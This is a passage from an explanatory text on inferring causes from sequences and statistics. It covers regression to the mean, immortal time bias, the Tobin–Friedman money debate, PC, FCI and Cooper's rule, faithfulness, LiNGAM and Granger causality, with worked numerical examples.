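An easy way to test for regression to the mean is to run the comparison backward. People whose second reading was 2 standard deviations above average will have averaged 1.2 standard deviations above average on the first. Their blood pressure seems to have risen over the same period that it fell in the group selected for high first readings. If a pill had lowered everyone's blood pressure, the rise in one group would not match the fall in the other.

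A clinic can avoid the problem by measuring patients again after selecting them but before treating them. Under the same assumptions, this second reading will average 1.2, and so will a third if nothing changes. Most of the misleading fall then happens before treatment starts. An untreated group chosen by the same rule is even better, because it will also show any improvement from other causes, such as a change in the weather.

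### Selection and survival

A sequence can also mislead when an observer sees only the cases in which the outcome occurred. Suppose a pump stops on half of all days and makes no difference to flooding. It will have stopped on about half of the days with a flood, so an insurer who sees only flood claims will see many failures followed by floods. The insurer can't tell whether failures matter without counting the days when the pump stopped and the cellar stayed dry, and the days when the cellar flooded with the pump running. The 1998 report on autism had the same weakness, since it began with children who were already ill.

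Selection for a treatment that starts late can depend on survival, because patients have to live long enough to receive it. Suppose 1,000 patients join a waiting list for an operation, and 10% of those still alive die each month. After six months 531 are alive, and half of them, about 266, have the operation. The operation has no effect, so patients continue to die at the same rate.

A year after joining the list, 53% of the patients who had the operation are alive, compared with 19% of those who didn't. The operation looks very successful only because everyone who died in the first six months counts as untreated. Epidemiologists call those six months "immortal time" because nobody in the treated group could have died during them.

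A period in which one group could not have had the outcome is a sign of this bias. Researchers can remove it by measuring survival in both groups from the day of the operation and leaving out anyone who had already died. Both groups then have a six-month survival rate of 53%. If patients have their operations on different days, time on the waiting list should count as untreated time, even for those who are treated later.

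Survival is only one form of selection. Admission to hospital is another, as in the earlier example of gallbladder inflammation and diabetes.

### Tobin's dispute with Friedman

One of the best-known arguments about the post hoc fallacy was between the American economists Milton Friedman and James Tobin. As the leading monetarist, Friedman thought changes in the amount of money were a major cause of booms and recessions. Tobin belonged to the Keynesian school, which put more weight on investment and government spending. Hammond (1996), in *Post Hoc Ergo Propter Hoc*, describes their 1970 exchange as partly a replay of one Friedman had had with other critics ten years earlier.

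Friedman and Schwartz compared money and business activity in the United States from 1870 to 1960. Because the amount of money kept rising in most recessions, they looked at its growth rate. On average, the growth rate peaked 18 months before business activity did and reached its low point 12 months before the end of a recession. Another way of dating the turning points reduced these leads to 7 and 4 months.

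In *Money and Income*, Tobin (1969) asked whether a lead like this could appear even if money had no effect on income. He built two models of the economy and compared the timing each produced.

#### The model in which money does nothing

Cagan explains the first model, which Tobin called "ultra-Keynesian". It works like this:

1. Banks and the central bank supply as much money as people want to hold. The amount of money responds to the economy and never affects it.
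2. People want to hold more money when they spend more, and also when they have more financial wealth, such as government bonds.
3. In a boom, tax revenue rises and the government's deficit shrinks, so it issues fewer new bonds. Companies issue more bonds to pay for investment, but not enough to make up the difference.
4. Financial wealth therefore grows more slowly, which reduces the growth of money while income is still rising.
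5. In a recession the deficit widens, wealth grows faster, and money growth picks up before income does.

A simplified version shows where the long lead comes from. Suppose income rises and falls in a smooth four-year cycle, about the average length Friedman and Schwartz report. The demand for money to spend grows fastest when income does, 12 months before income peaks. The demand for money that comes from wealth grows fastest when the deficit is largest, at income's low point, 24 months before the peak. If both are equally strong, total money growth peaks halfway between, 18 months before income does.

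The exact figure depends on the assumption of equal strength, and other proportions would give a lead of 12 to 24 months. A smooth cycle also gives the same lead at low points as at peaks, whereas in the real data the two differ. But a lead of about the right length can arise even when money has no effect.

#### The model in which money drives income

Tobin based the second model on Friedman's own theory of the demand for money:

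1. The central bank changes the amount of money, whatever the state of the economy.
2. The amount people want to hold depends on their "permanent income", the income they expect over the long run. They revise this gradually as their current income changes.
3. Suppose the central bank increases the amount of money by 1%. In the simplest case, permanent income must rise by 1% before people are willing to hold the extra money. If this year's income makes up one third of permanent income, it has to rise by 3%.
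4. The next year, permanent income has already adjusted, so income needs to be only 1% above its original level.

Income reacts immediately and by more than money does, then falls back. There is hardly any delay between cause and effect. In the same four-year cycle, if permanent income closes the gap with current income at a rate of one third a year, money growth peaks less than two months before income, and the amount of money peaks about ten months after income.

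| | Money growth peaks before income by | Amount of money peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Money does nothing (simplified) | 18 months | 6 months before income |
| Money drives income (simplified) | Under 2 months | 10 months after income |
| Friedman and Schwartz's data | 18 months | Too few peaks to date |

An observer who relied on timing would get both models wrong. Money would seem to drive income in the model where it has no effect, and to follow income in the other.

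At a 1969 conference of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, Tobin concluded that timing "is no evidence about causation whatsoever". He also argued that the monetarists undermined their own case by complaining that the Federal Reserve had let the amount of money rise in booms and fall in recessions. If it had, the association between money and income partly reflected the central bank's response to the economy, and the monetarists could not also treat it as evidence of money's effect. Tobin compared doing so to finding that shoe sales rise and fall with national income and then trying to control national income by regulating shoe production.

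#### Friedman's reply

According to Tobin, Friedman replied that he knew better than to infer causation from timing. Tobin answered that, in that case, readers could ignore all the pages about timing, which they might have taken for an argument about causes.

Friedman had some grounds for this reply, because he and Schwartz had already written that the production of dressmakers' pins might lead the business cycle just as regularly as money does, and that this would persuade nobody that pins cause recessions. They thought money deserved more attention because it is involved in almost every transaction and there are plausible ways for it to affect the whole economy.

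Their main evidence was historical. They looked for large changes in the money supply that business conditions at the time could not explain. From 1896 to 1913, for example, new gold mines and better extraction methods increased the money supply. American economic growth would by itself have sent gold abroad, so it can't explain the increase. In 1920 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, and in 1936 and 1937 it doubled the reserves that banks had to hold. Money and business both contracted after each of these decisions.

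Cagan adds the case of 1914, when a banking panic occurred but a 1908 law let banks issue emergency notes. The money supply did not fall much, and no severe recession followed. This is evidence against the idea that panics cause recessions regardless of what happens to the money supply.

Such cases are more informative than an average lead, but they depend on judgments about why each change happened. According to HET Website, critics accused Friedman and Schwartz of choosing evidence like criminal prosecutors. Central banks also act for reasons, and whatever led the Federal Reserve to act in 1920 may have affected business in ways that did not depend on the Federal Reserve's action.

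Friedman also objected to the first model itself. In most theories people want more money in a boom, so if the money supply followed demand, it would rise and fall with income or slightly after it. Tobin reversed this order by assuming that the demand for money falls in a boom. Cagan calls the assumptions behind this fragile. For most of American history the government's deficit was small, and changes in it would have affected wealth too little to make money lead income.

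Kaldor had a simpler explanation that doesn't need large deficits. When people plan to spend more, they need more money straight away, and banks provide it. Production takes longer to respond. The same spending plans therefore raise both money and income, but money rises first.

#### Whether timing is no evidence at all

Timing is some evidence about causes, even though Tobin showed that a lead doesn't prove causation. In Tobin's own comparison, one model predicts a long lead and the other a short one, so the long lead in the data counts against the second model. Cagan concludes more narrowly that the demand for money must depend on more than permanent income, and that people take time to adjust. Money could then still affect income, but with a longer delay.

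Cagan also defends leads as evidence more generally. A lead is not conclusive, but a fairly long one is less likely to come from feedback, and it deserves some weight when there are independent reasons to expect an effect.

In this case, though, the lead deserves very little weight, because Friedman and Schwartz compared the growth of money with the level of business activity. In any smooth cycle, growth peaks a quarter of a cycle before the level does. Even if money and income rose and fell together, money growth would peak 12 months before income in a four-year cycle. Those 12 months account for all of the average lead at low points and two thirds of it at peaks. The remaining six months at peaks are about one standard deviation of the lead across cycles, which was seven months.

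## Testing a sequence with conditional independence

An observer with records of A, B and C can test for a common cause without intervening. The barometer and cellar examples have the same order of events and the same overall association between B and C, but we can tell them apart by sorting 1,000 days by whether A occurred.

| What happened | Days | Storms (barometer) | Floods (cellar) |
|---|---|---|---|
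| A and B | 400 | 280 (70%) | 232 (58%) |
| A but not B | 100 | 70 (70%) | 22 (22%) |
| B but not A | 100 | 10 (10%) | 58 (58%) |
| Neither | 400 | 40 (10%) | 88 (22%) |

Among days with the same pressure, storms are equally common whatever the needle's position. In the cellar example, B (whether the pump stopped) screens off the voltage from the flood. Once we know B, also knowing the voltage doesn't help us predict the flood.

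### Running the test

Real counts never match this exactly, so the observer has to decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, describe the standard chi-squared test for data in categories. To test whether B and C are independent given A:

1. Divide the days into those with A and those without.
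2. In each group, calculate how many days of each kind to expect if B and C were unrelated. For days with both, this is (days with B × days with C) / days in the group.
3. For every cell of both tables, calculate (observed − expected)² / expected, and add up the results.
4. Compare the total with a threshold. With two groups and yes-or-no events, chance alone takes the total above 5.99 in about 5% of samples.

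In the cellar, 254 floods follow the 500 days with a voltage drop. If the pump made no difference, we would expect 203.2 of them on the 400 days when it stopped, but there are 232. The full set of tests gives:

| Test | Barometer | Cellar |
|---|---|---|
| B and C, given A | 0 | 91.6 |
| A and C, given B | 286.1 | 0 |

The zeros appear only because the example uses exact proportions. Real data on two independent events would give a total of about 2 on average.

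Suppose the owner of the cellar has only 50 days of records, and the flood counts match the expected numbers, rounded to whole floods. Floods follow 12 of 20 days with A and B, 1 of 5 with A alone, 3 of 5 with B alone and 4 of 20 with neither. Floods are three times as common when the pump stops, yet the total for B and C given A is 5.74, just under the threshold. The owner would need about 105 days of records for an 80% chance of detecting the pump's effect. A small sample can therefore make dependent events look independent, which matters because the method treats independence as evidence about causes.

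Holding more variables fixed makes the problem worse. Ten yes-or-no variables divide the days into 1,024 groups, which is more than the number of days observed.

### Graphs with the same independences

The cellar data show that B screens off A from C, but three different graphs imply this:

- the chain, A → B → C
- the reversed chain, A ← B ← C
- the fork from B, A ← B → C

Each graph gives its own recipe for the probability of a day on which all three events occur, and all three recipes give the same answer:

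chain: P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.232

reversed chain: P(C) × P(B | C) × P(A | B) = 0.4 × 0.725 × 0.8 = 0.232

fork: P(B) × P(A | B) × P(C | B) = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.232

The other seven combinations of events match too, so no amount of additional records would distinguish the three graphs. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are called Markov equivalent. The collider A → B ← C is not equivalent to these three, because it makes A and C independent until we hold B fixed.

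Under the general rule, which Ni (2026) explains in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, two graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not linked. This rule sorts the 25 possible graphs of three events into 11 classes. Graphs in the same class can imply different effects for the same intervention. In the chain and the fork from B, switching off the pump causes floods, while in the reversed chain it has no effect on them.

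Long sequences are particularly hard because a chain of n events has n equivalent graphs, one for each event that could be the starting point, with all arrows leading away from it. In a simulation in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026), an algorithm called FLOP recovered the links in chains of 50 variables but had to orient them at random. The same algorithm did well on the random graphs commonly used as benchmarks, because those graphs usually have few equivalents. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm can orient the links in an undated chain of events.

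### The PC algorithm

With more than a few variables, nobody can compare all the graphs by hand. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, finds the equivalence class through a series of independence tests:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Test each linked pair for independence, first holding nothing fixed, then one neighbouring variable, then two, and so on. On finding an independence, delete the link and record which variables were held fixed.
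3. Look at every trio X – Z – Y in which X and Y have no link. If Z was not among the variables that made X and Y independent, Z is a collider, so draw arrows from X and Y to Z.
4. Orient any other link for which one direction would create a loop or a collider that step 3 did not find.

On the 1,000 cellar days, every pair of events is dependent before any variable is held fixed. A and C become independent when B is held fixed, so the algorithm deletes the link between them. This also means B is not a collider. The output is A – B – C with no arrows, and the direction of both links then comes from the order of events.

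The 50-day sample shows how errors spread. The overall association between voltage (A) and floods (C) is too weak to pass the test, so the first round removes the link between them. The next round removes the link between the pump (B) and floods, because the test statistic of 5.74 is below the threshold of 5.99. The output links the voltage to the pump but gives the floods no cause.

### FCI and hidden causes

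PC also assumes that no two variables share a cause missing from the data. Suppose the observer of the barometer never recorded the pressure. The needle and the storm are dependent, and PC has no other variable to hold fixed, so it keeps the link between them. If we then use the order of events to direct the link, we get an arrow from the needle to the storm, which is wrong.

The FCI (fast causal inference) algorithm drops this assumption. It starts as PC does but then runs more tests, holding other sets of variables fixed, because hidden causes can leave false links that PC's tests would not remove. It also marks each end of a link separately. In a link between X and Y, a tail at X means that X causes Y, an arrowhead at X means that it does not, and a circle at X means that the tests do not determine whether it does.

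For the needle and the storm, FCI gives a link with a circle at each end. The storm came later and so cannot have moved the needle, which means the circle at the storm can be replaced with an arrowhead. The circle at the needle remains because either the needle causes the storm or something unrecorded causes both, and two variables alone are not enough to tell which.

This caution requires more tests and yields fewer firm conclusions. Even a collider is less informative than under PC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two hidden causes, one shared by X and Z and the other by Z and Y, produce the same independences as X → Z ← Y.

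### What the order adds

If there are no hidden common causes, the order decides between any graphs that the tests can't distinguish. The eight graphs compatible with the order A, B, C each link a different set of pairs of events, so no two are equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Pearl's general theorem that the probabilities determine the graph if the order is complete, there are no hidden common causes, every combination of values is possible, and the graph contains no arrow that isn't needed to fit the data.

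With hidden causes, the order is still surprisingly powerful. Suppose that:

- A, B and C happened in that order
- every pair of them is dependent
- A and C are independent given B

If faithfulness holds, meaning that every independence comes from the graph and none from effects that cancel each other out, then B causes C and the two have no confounder.

1. B came after A, so it did not cause A. They are dependent, so either A causes B, a hidden cause affects both, or both of these are true. In every case an arrow points into B.
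2. If B and C also shared a hidden cause, another arrow would point into B. B would then be a collider, and holding it fixed would make A and C dependent. They are independent given B, so there is no such cause.
3. B and C are nevertheless dependent, and C came too late to cause B. The only remaining explanation is that B causes C.

If there is no confounder, the owner can also use old records to predict that switching off the pump will cause floods on 58% of days. This prediction holds whether the voltage drop itself stops the pump or something else, such as lightning, causes both the voltage drop and the pump's stopping.

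A different cellar shows why the second step works. Here the pump has no effect on floods, but heavy rain, which nobody records, can stop the pump and flood the cellar. Heavy rain and voltage drops each occur on half of all days, independently of each other. The pump stops on 90% of days with both, 50% of days with one and 10% of days with neither. Floods follow 70% of days with heavy rain and 10% of days without it.

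The cellar then floods on 52% of the days when the pump stops and 28% of the days when it runs, so the pump appears to matter. But when the pump stops, the cellar floods on 49% of the days with a voltage drop and 60% of the days without one. If the voltage held steady, rain is more likely to have stopped the pump, so a flood is also more likely. The association between voltage and floods on these days reveals the hidden cause.

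The same reasoning gives a different answer for the barometer. The needle and the storm are independent conditional on pressure, so under faithfulness the needle does not cause the storm. Pressure must cause at least one of them. If hidden causes accounted for both of its links, pressure would be a collider, and conditioning on it would not make the needle and the storm independent. Determining which one it causes takes knowledge of meteorology, because the tests can't show this.

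### Cooper's rule

This use of three variables goes back to *A Simple Constraint-Based Algorithm for Efficiently Mining Observational Databases for Causal Relationships* (Cooper, 1997). Cooper's method was one of the first to identify a cause without working out the whole graph, according to *A Logical Characterization of Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2012). The method needs one variable that the other two do not cause, such as an event that came before them or a patient's sex in a medical database.

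Cooper listed 96 ways in which three such variables could be connected, with and without hidden causes. Only three of them produce the required pattern, and in all three B causes C without confounding. They differ only in whether A causes B, shares a hidden cause with B, or does both.

B causes C in 32 of the 96 graphs, but the rule misses this in 29 of them. For example, it will not identify the pump as a cause if the voltage drop also contributes to floods by another route. So failing the test is not evidence that B has no effect on C.

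False positives are a more serious danger. In 71 of the 96 graphs, A and B are dependent, B and C are dependent, and A and C remain dependent given B. If a test on too little data misses that last dependence, Cooper's original rule will wrongly identify B as a cause. With 400 days of records from the rainy cellar, the expected proportions give a total of 4.9 for voltage and floods given the pump, which is below the threshold, so the original rule would identify the pump as a cause of the floods.

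Cooper suggested also requiring A and C to be dependent overall, as the version above does. This requirement prevents the observer's mistake here, because voltage drops and floods are unrelated in the rainy cellar. It would not help if the voltage were weakly connected to the weather.

Later work relaxed the conditions. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Conditional Two-sample Test* (2020) gives a version in which it is enough to know that B does not cause A, and *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) extends the rule to systems with causal loops. The 2016 paper also describes Trigger, a closely related method in genetics. A person's DNA can affect how active their genes are, but gene activity does not change the DNA, so DNA can serve as A even when the data has no dates.

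It is hard to say how often the rule is right in practice. *A simulation study of three related causal data mining algorithms* (2022) mentions an application to 41,000 records of infant births and deaths with 87 variables. It produced nine relationships, eight of which seemed plausibly causal. That is encouraging, but plausibility is a weak test because a confounded relationship can be plausible too.

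If no variable is known to come first, a second cause of B can be used instead. Suppose voltage drops and blocked filters are unrelated, both are associated with the pump's stopping, and each is independent of floods given the pump. The pump is then a collider between the two, so it cannot be a cause of either. *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (2012) calls this arrangement a Y structure and explains that it identifies an unconfounded effect of the pump on floods, even if other causes are hidden.

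### Sorting variables into periods

Researchers often know only part of the order. A study that follows children may record dozens of facts in each period of life without showing their order within that period. A link between two periods must point forward, and that arrow can then determine the direction of other links. Suppose A comes from an earlier period than B and C, and the tests give A – B – C with B not a collider. The link between A and B must point to B because A came first. The link between B and C must then point to C, because an arrow from C to B would make B a collider.

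*Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (Bang, Witte and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with seven links among facts about a child's life. Conditional independence alone establishes the direction of two links, and dividing the facts into early life, childhood and adolescence raises that number to six.

Detail about the early periods is usually more useful, because orienting the early arrows helps orient later ones. Bang and Didelez (2023), in *Do we become wiser with time?*, confirmed this in simulations. In densely connected graphs, a rough division of the early variables could be more useful than a detailed division of the later ones. The gains were larger when the graphs had few links. In their simplified example of a birth study, knowing that the mother's age came first and smoking during pregnancy second is enough to orient the whole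 graph, without deciding whether the length of the pregnancy comes before the baby's weight.

Knowing the order of events also lets an algorithm skip some tests, and the errors they would bring, because checking for a direct link between two events never requires holding fixed an event that came after both. Bang and colleagues built this into a version of PC and ran it on simulated data with up to 40 variables. In their main results, for 20 variables and 1,000 observations, the algorithm found more of the true links when it had more detailed knowledge of the order, with little or no increase in the proportion of false ones.

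*Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) notes that knowing the temporal order does not affect whether a link exists. With limited data, however, it does change how many of the true links an algorithm finds.

Reversing arrows to fit the temporal order after PC has finished can leave a graph that contradicts the conditional independence tests. *Interpretable confidence regions for causal discovery* (2026) instead uses the order within PC and discards a run as invalid if its arrows cannot be reconciled. Such a conflict is a reason to recheck the dates and the sample size.

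In *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables*, Bang and Didelez (2025) proved that a version of FCI that uses the order of periods produces no false conclusions when its tests are correct, even if some causes are hidden. Nobody yet knows whether its rules find everything that the order and the test results imply.

### When effects cancel

All of these methods except Pearl's theorem rely on faithfulness. Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, show how it can fail with a model of three variables. Suppose U is how ill a patient is, V₁ is the dose of a drug and V₂ is the patient's symptoms a week later. Nobody records U. With U and V₁ both scaled to have a variance of 1:

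V₁ = aU + noise

V₂ = bU + cV₁ + noise

covariance of V₁ and V₂ = ab + c

The product ab is the association due to illness, and c is the effect of the drug. If c = −ab, the two cancel exactly, as when a = 0.6, b = 0.5 and c = −0.3. Sicker patients receive higher doses and have worse symptoms, but the drug relieves symptoms by just enough to offset this association. Dose and symptoms are therefore independent in the records, and an algorithm that assumes faithfulness will wrongly infer that the drug has no effect.

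Cancellation can also occur without hidden causes, if A raises C through B and lowers it directly. PC would find A and C independent, but dependent given B, and would draw an arrow from C back to B. Someone who knows the order can see that this is impossible, because C comes after B. If there are no hidden causes, they can avoid the error by using Pearl's theorem. For each event, they look for the smallest set of earlier events that makes the other earlier ones irrelevant to it. A and B each remain relevant to C given the other, so the observer keeps both arrows into C.

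Exact cancellation may be rare, but near-cancellation has almost the same result. If c is −0.29 in the drug example, the correlation between dose and symptoms is about 0.009. Detecting it 80% of the time would take records from roughly 90,000 patients. An experiment that randomly assigned doses over the same range would need about 120 patients.

Cooper's rule can give a wrong answer when a measurement is very accurate, even without any cancellation. Soares and colleagues describe the general case, in which a recorded variable is almost a copy of a hidden cause. For example, a weather front arrives, a barometer's needle falls and a storm follows, but nobody records the pressure itself. If the needle tracks pressure perfectly, it contains all the information the front provides about the storm. All three pairs of variables are then dependent, the front and the storm are independent given the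 needle, and the events occur in the order the rule requires. Cooper's rule therefore wrongly identifies the needle as an unconfounded cause of storms.

The data would eventually show that an instrument is imperfect, but this might take too long. Suppose pressure drops on 80% of days with a front and 20% of days without one, and the needle is right 99% of the time. It would then take about 16,000 days of records, or over 40 years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining association between front and storm.

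Selection and feedback can also make the rule fail. Selection can make unrelated conditions look associated, as in the earlier example of hospital inpatients. *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (2022) gives several more graphs that produce Cooper's pattern under selection. According to *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021), feedback systems that fully compensate for disturbances can produce independences that are misleading about their causes.

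### Why independence is hard to test

Yes-or-no events are easy to test because the observer can compare days on which B had exactly the same value. If B is a water level or a time of day, no two days match exactly, so every test relies on some assumption about how days with similar values of B compare. The most common test for continuous data assumes a bell-shaped joint distribution, in which a partial correlation of zero means conditional independence. Averin and colleagues caution that if this assumption is false, the test can give wrong answers no matter how large the sample is.

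Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that if a test for continuous data keeps its false alarm rate at 5% in every case of conditional independence, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting conditional dependence when it exists. A useful test must therefore make some assumptions about how the data are distributed.

### The dispute over faithfulness

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence. If a, b and c were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability that c = −ab would be zero. Spirtes, Glymour, Scheines and Meek proved results of this kind in the 1990s for common types of causal graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats faithfulness similarly, as advice to prefer a graph that implies an independence over one that merely permits it.

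Critics have challenged this defence on several grounds. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that violations are widespread. Many systems have evolved or been built to cancel disturbances, so their parameters are not random draws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a gene that codes for a protein and suppresses another gene that codes for the same protein. A more familiar example is a heater controlled by a thermostat, which burns more fuel on cold days to keep the room at the same temperature, so fuel use and room temperature look unrelated.

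The statistician David Freedman objected that researchers had not shown that the algorithms' assumptions held in the data they were analysing. James Robins and Larry Wasserman challenged the argument from coincidence. Cooper's rule is to infer that there is no confounder rather than one whose influence cancels, because such cancellation would be a coincidence. Robins and Wasserman argued that most observational studies have so many possible common causes that the absence of all of them would also be a remarkable coincidence.

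A mathematical objection is that effects can nearly cancel even when they don't cancel exactly. If we draw a, b and c evenly from −1 to 1, the covariance ab + c is exactly zero with probability zero, but it lies within 0.05 of zero about 5% of the time. Kugler and colleagues report two results that make this worrying. Robins and others proved in 2003 that under faithfulness alone, no method can guarantee a given accuracy at any fixed sample size, because some faithful graphs are too close to unfaithful ones. Assuming that no relevant correlation is weaker than some minimum restores the guarantee, but Uhler and others showed in 2013 that violations of this stronger assumption have a nonzero probability and become more common as graphs gain variables and links.

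The defence therefore works against exact coincidences, but near coincidences can still mislead a researcher with finite data. A finding of independence is more reliable when the sample is large, there are few variables, and no part of the system is designed to offset the effects of another.

Two proposals from 2026 try to improve on this position. Kugler and colleagues argue that researchers choose assumptions largely by convention. They compare faithfulness with "covariance-faithfulness", under which every partial correlation of zero must come from the graph. Neither condition implies the other, neither can be tested, and the original argument from coincidence supports both equally, yet most of the literature relies on faithfulness. They want researchers to state when an assumption would fail and to test algorithms under increasingly severe violations. No particular conclusion would be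 safer as a result, but users would know which risks they are taking. Kugler and colleagues also think a known time order deserves serious consideration as an assumption, since many studies measure their variables at known times.

Soares and colleagues propose replacing exact independence with a limit, which they call naturalness, on how strong an effect a weak association can conceal. An earlier version, by Zhang and Spirtes, requires the correlation to be at least k times the size of the effect. If k is 0.1, a correlation of 0.009 allows an effect no larger than 0.09, which would rule out the drug's effect of −0.29. The result depends on the limit chosen, and Soares and colleagues suggest learning it from past experiments on similar problems. A hospital could set the limit by checking how well associations had predicted the results of randomised trials elsewhere, then apply it to its own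 records.

This provides some evidence for the assumption, which faithfulness lacks. But the method requires good trials of similar questions, and someone must judge which questions are similar. It also handles only one treatment and one outcome, plus background variables that neither causes.

### Direction from noise

Data also contain information that conditional independence does not use. When the order is unknown, the shape of the random variation can sometimes show which way a causal arrow points. Suppose X causes Y, with Y = X + N, where X and N are independent coin tosses worth +1 or −1. Predicting Y from X leaves an error of N, which is independent of X. The best straight-line prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which is exactly right when Y is 2 or −2 but too high or too low by 1 when Y is 0. This error is uncorrelated with Y, but its size depends on Y, so only the true direction leaves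 an error independent of the predictor.

LiNGAM, a method published in 2006, uses this asymmetry to find the direction of every arrow in a graph. As Ni explains, it requires straight-line relationships and noise that does not follow a bell curve. With bell-shaped noise, the errors are independent in both directions and the asymmetry vanishes. Curved relationships can restore it if the noise is added to the effect. Knowing that every variable has the same amount of noise can also restore it, but changing one variable's units from metres to centimetres would make the amounts unequal.

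Basic LiNGAM can also give wrong results when there are hidden common causes or measurement errors, and noise that is close to a bell curve gives little information in a small sample. For dated events, time order is usually a better guide to causal direction than noise, which is more useful for variables recorded at the same time, such as the answers to a single survey.

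## Testing whether one time series helps predict another

The owner of a cellar might measure the mains voltage and the water level every hour, instead of noting only whether each event happened on a given day. Statisticians call measurements repeated at regular intervals a time series. Comparing the two series shows whether changes in one regularly follow changes in the other, and after how long, as well as whether the two occur together.

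The usual test is for Granger causality. A series X Granger-causes a series Y if adding X's past values improves predictions of Y that already use Y's own past and any other information included. Despite the name, Granger causality means that X helps predict Y, not that changing X would change Y.

### Granger's definition and the test

Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, counts series X as a cause of series Y if "all the information in the universe" up to the previous period predicts Y more accurately than the same information without the past of X.

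Granger called the use of all the information in the universe the "one completely unreal aspect" of his definition. In practice, researchers test a version that uses only a chosen set of series, and Granger warned that leaving out a relevant series could produce "spurious causality".

To test whether X helps predict Y, a researcher fits two regressions:

restricted: Y(t) = c + a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₘY(t−m) + error

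full: Y(t) = c + a₁Y(t−1) + … + aₘY(t−m) + b₁X(t−1) + … + bₘX(t−m) + error

The number of past periods included is m, and any other series in the analysis go into both regressions. If the past of X adds nothing, every b is zero. But extra predictors almost always improve the fit a little by chance, so the researcher calculates:

F = [(S₁ − S₂) / m] / [S₂ / (n − 2m − 1)]

Here S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared errors in the restricted and full regressions, and n is the number of periods. With 100 periods and one lag, F exceeds about 3.9 by chance in 5% of samples. *Estimation of Granger causality through Artificial Neural Networks* uses a common measure of the link's strength, the logarithm of the ratio of the restricted regression's error variance to the full regression's.

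A model can fit old data well but forecast badly. Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), who studied whether advertising affects consumption, therefore preferred to judge the two models by their forecasts for periods not used to fit them.

### A false positive from a hidden driver

Suppose that a series Z affects X after one period and Y after two, and that nobody records Z:

X(t) = Z(t−1) + noise

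Y(t) = Z(t−2) + noise

Z and both noise terms each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to each other and to their own past. Y then has a variance of 2, and its own past does not help predict it. But X(t−1) contains Z(t−2), the same value that affects Y(t). The best prediction of Y(t) is half of X(t−1), which reduces the error variance from 2 to 1.5. The past of X therefore explains a quarter of the variance of Y.

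With 100 periods, F would be about 32, far above the threshold. The past of Y does not help predict X. Setting X to a different value would not change Y, even though these results look like clear evidence that X causes Y.

This has the same structure as the barometer example, with Z as the air pressure, X as the needle and Y as the weather. If Z were recorded, both regressions would include its past values, and the error variance would be 1 with or without X.

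More data would only make the false result look more certain. The pattern of delays can help, because a hidden driver can't produce every pattern. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a hidden driver can create a one-way result only if it takes longer to reach the apparent effect than the apparent cause. The paper suggests discarding any result that runs in both directions. That removes some false positives but also discards real feedback, and the false link from X to Y would remain. A researcher with a one-way result should look for something that could have reached X first.

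### Sampling, measurement error and trends

Measurements can be too far apart to show that one series helps predict another. Suppose X affects Y after one hour, but readings of both come only every two hours. The value of X that affects each reading of Y then falls between two readings of X. If X varies unpredictably from hour to hour, the link disappears from the data. If X changes slowly, the missing value resembles the readings on either side, so X and Y seem to be related within the same period. Granger described this second case and suspected that many apparently simultaneous effects in economics would vanish with more frequent data. Infrequent readings can also make a one-way effect look as if it runs in both directions.

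A stronger form of Granger causality still holds when the sampling interval changes, according to *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* (2016). But this form combines lagged and same-period associations, so it can't show which series is the cause.

Adding the right series to the test may not remove a false link if that series is measured with error. In the hidden-driver example, suppose somebody records Z with an error that also has a variance of 1. Predicting Y from this record alone gives an error variance of 1.5. Adding X lowers it to 1.33 because X provides a second imperfect reading of Z, so X still appears to be a cause. Granger discussed a similar case, in which two series are noisy copies of an unrecorded one, and concluded that neither copy is a cause.

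Series that drift are another common source of false links. Suppose two unrelated series each retain 95% of their value from one period to the next. A correlation between them over 500 periods is about as uncertain as one from 26 independent pairs. A test that treats the 500 pairs as independent would give a false positive about two thirds of the time.

Granger's regressions avoid most of this problem by including Y's own past. However, the usual threshold for F assumes that the series are stationary, meaning that their average, spread and relationships don't change over time. The threshold is unreliable for a random walk, in which every shock is permanent, or for a series close to one. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Clive W.J. Granger* notes that most macroeconomic series have trends of this kind, and that Granger showed that applying methods for stationary data to them can give misleading results.

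Researchers often respond by analysing changes from one period to the next instead of levels. This removes a steady trend, but it also discards information about how the levels move together over the long run. In the extreme case where two series rise in straight lines, past values of either one predict the other perfectly, and Granger saw no way to decide whether one causes the other.

Anticipation also produces Granger causality, often in the wrong direction. In one of Granger's examples, Y always equals the next value of X, so yesterday's Y predicts today's X perfectly. Good forecasts can have a similar effect. The number of sandbags in a town can improve predictions of the river's level beyond the river's own past, because the people stacking them have heard about rain upstream. If the researcher adds the flood forecasts to both regressions, the sandbags should no longer improve the prediction.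 The dispute over money and income depended on similar questions about what people knew and when.

### Combining lags with independence tests

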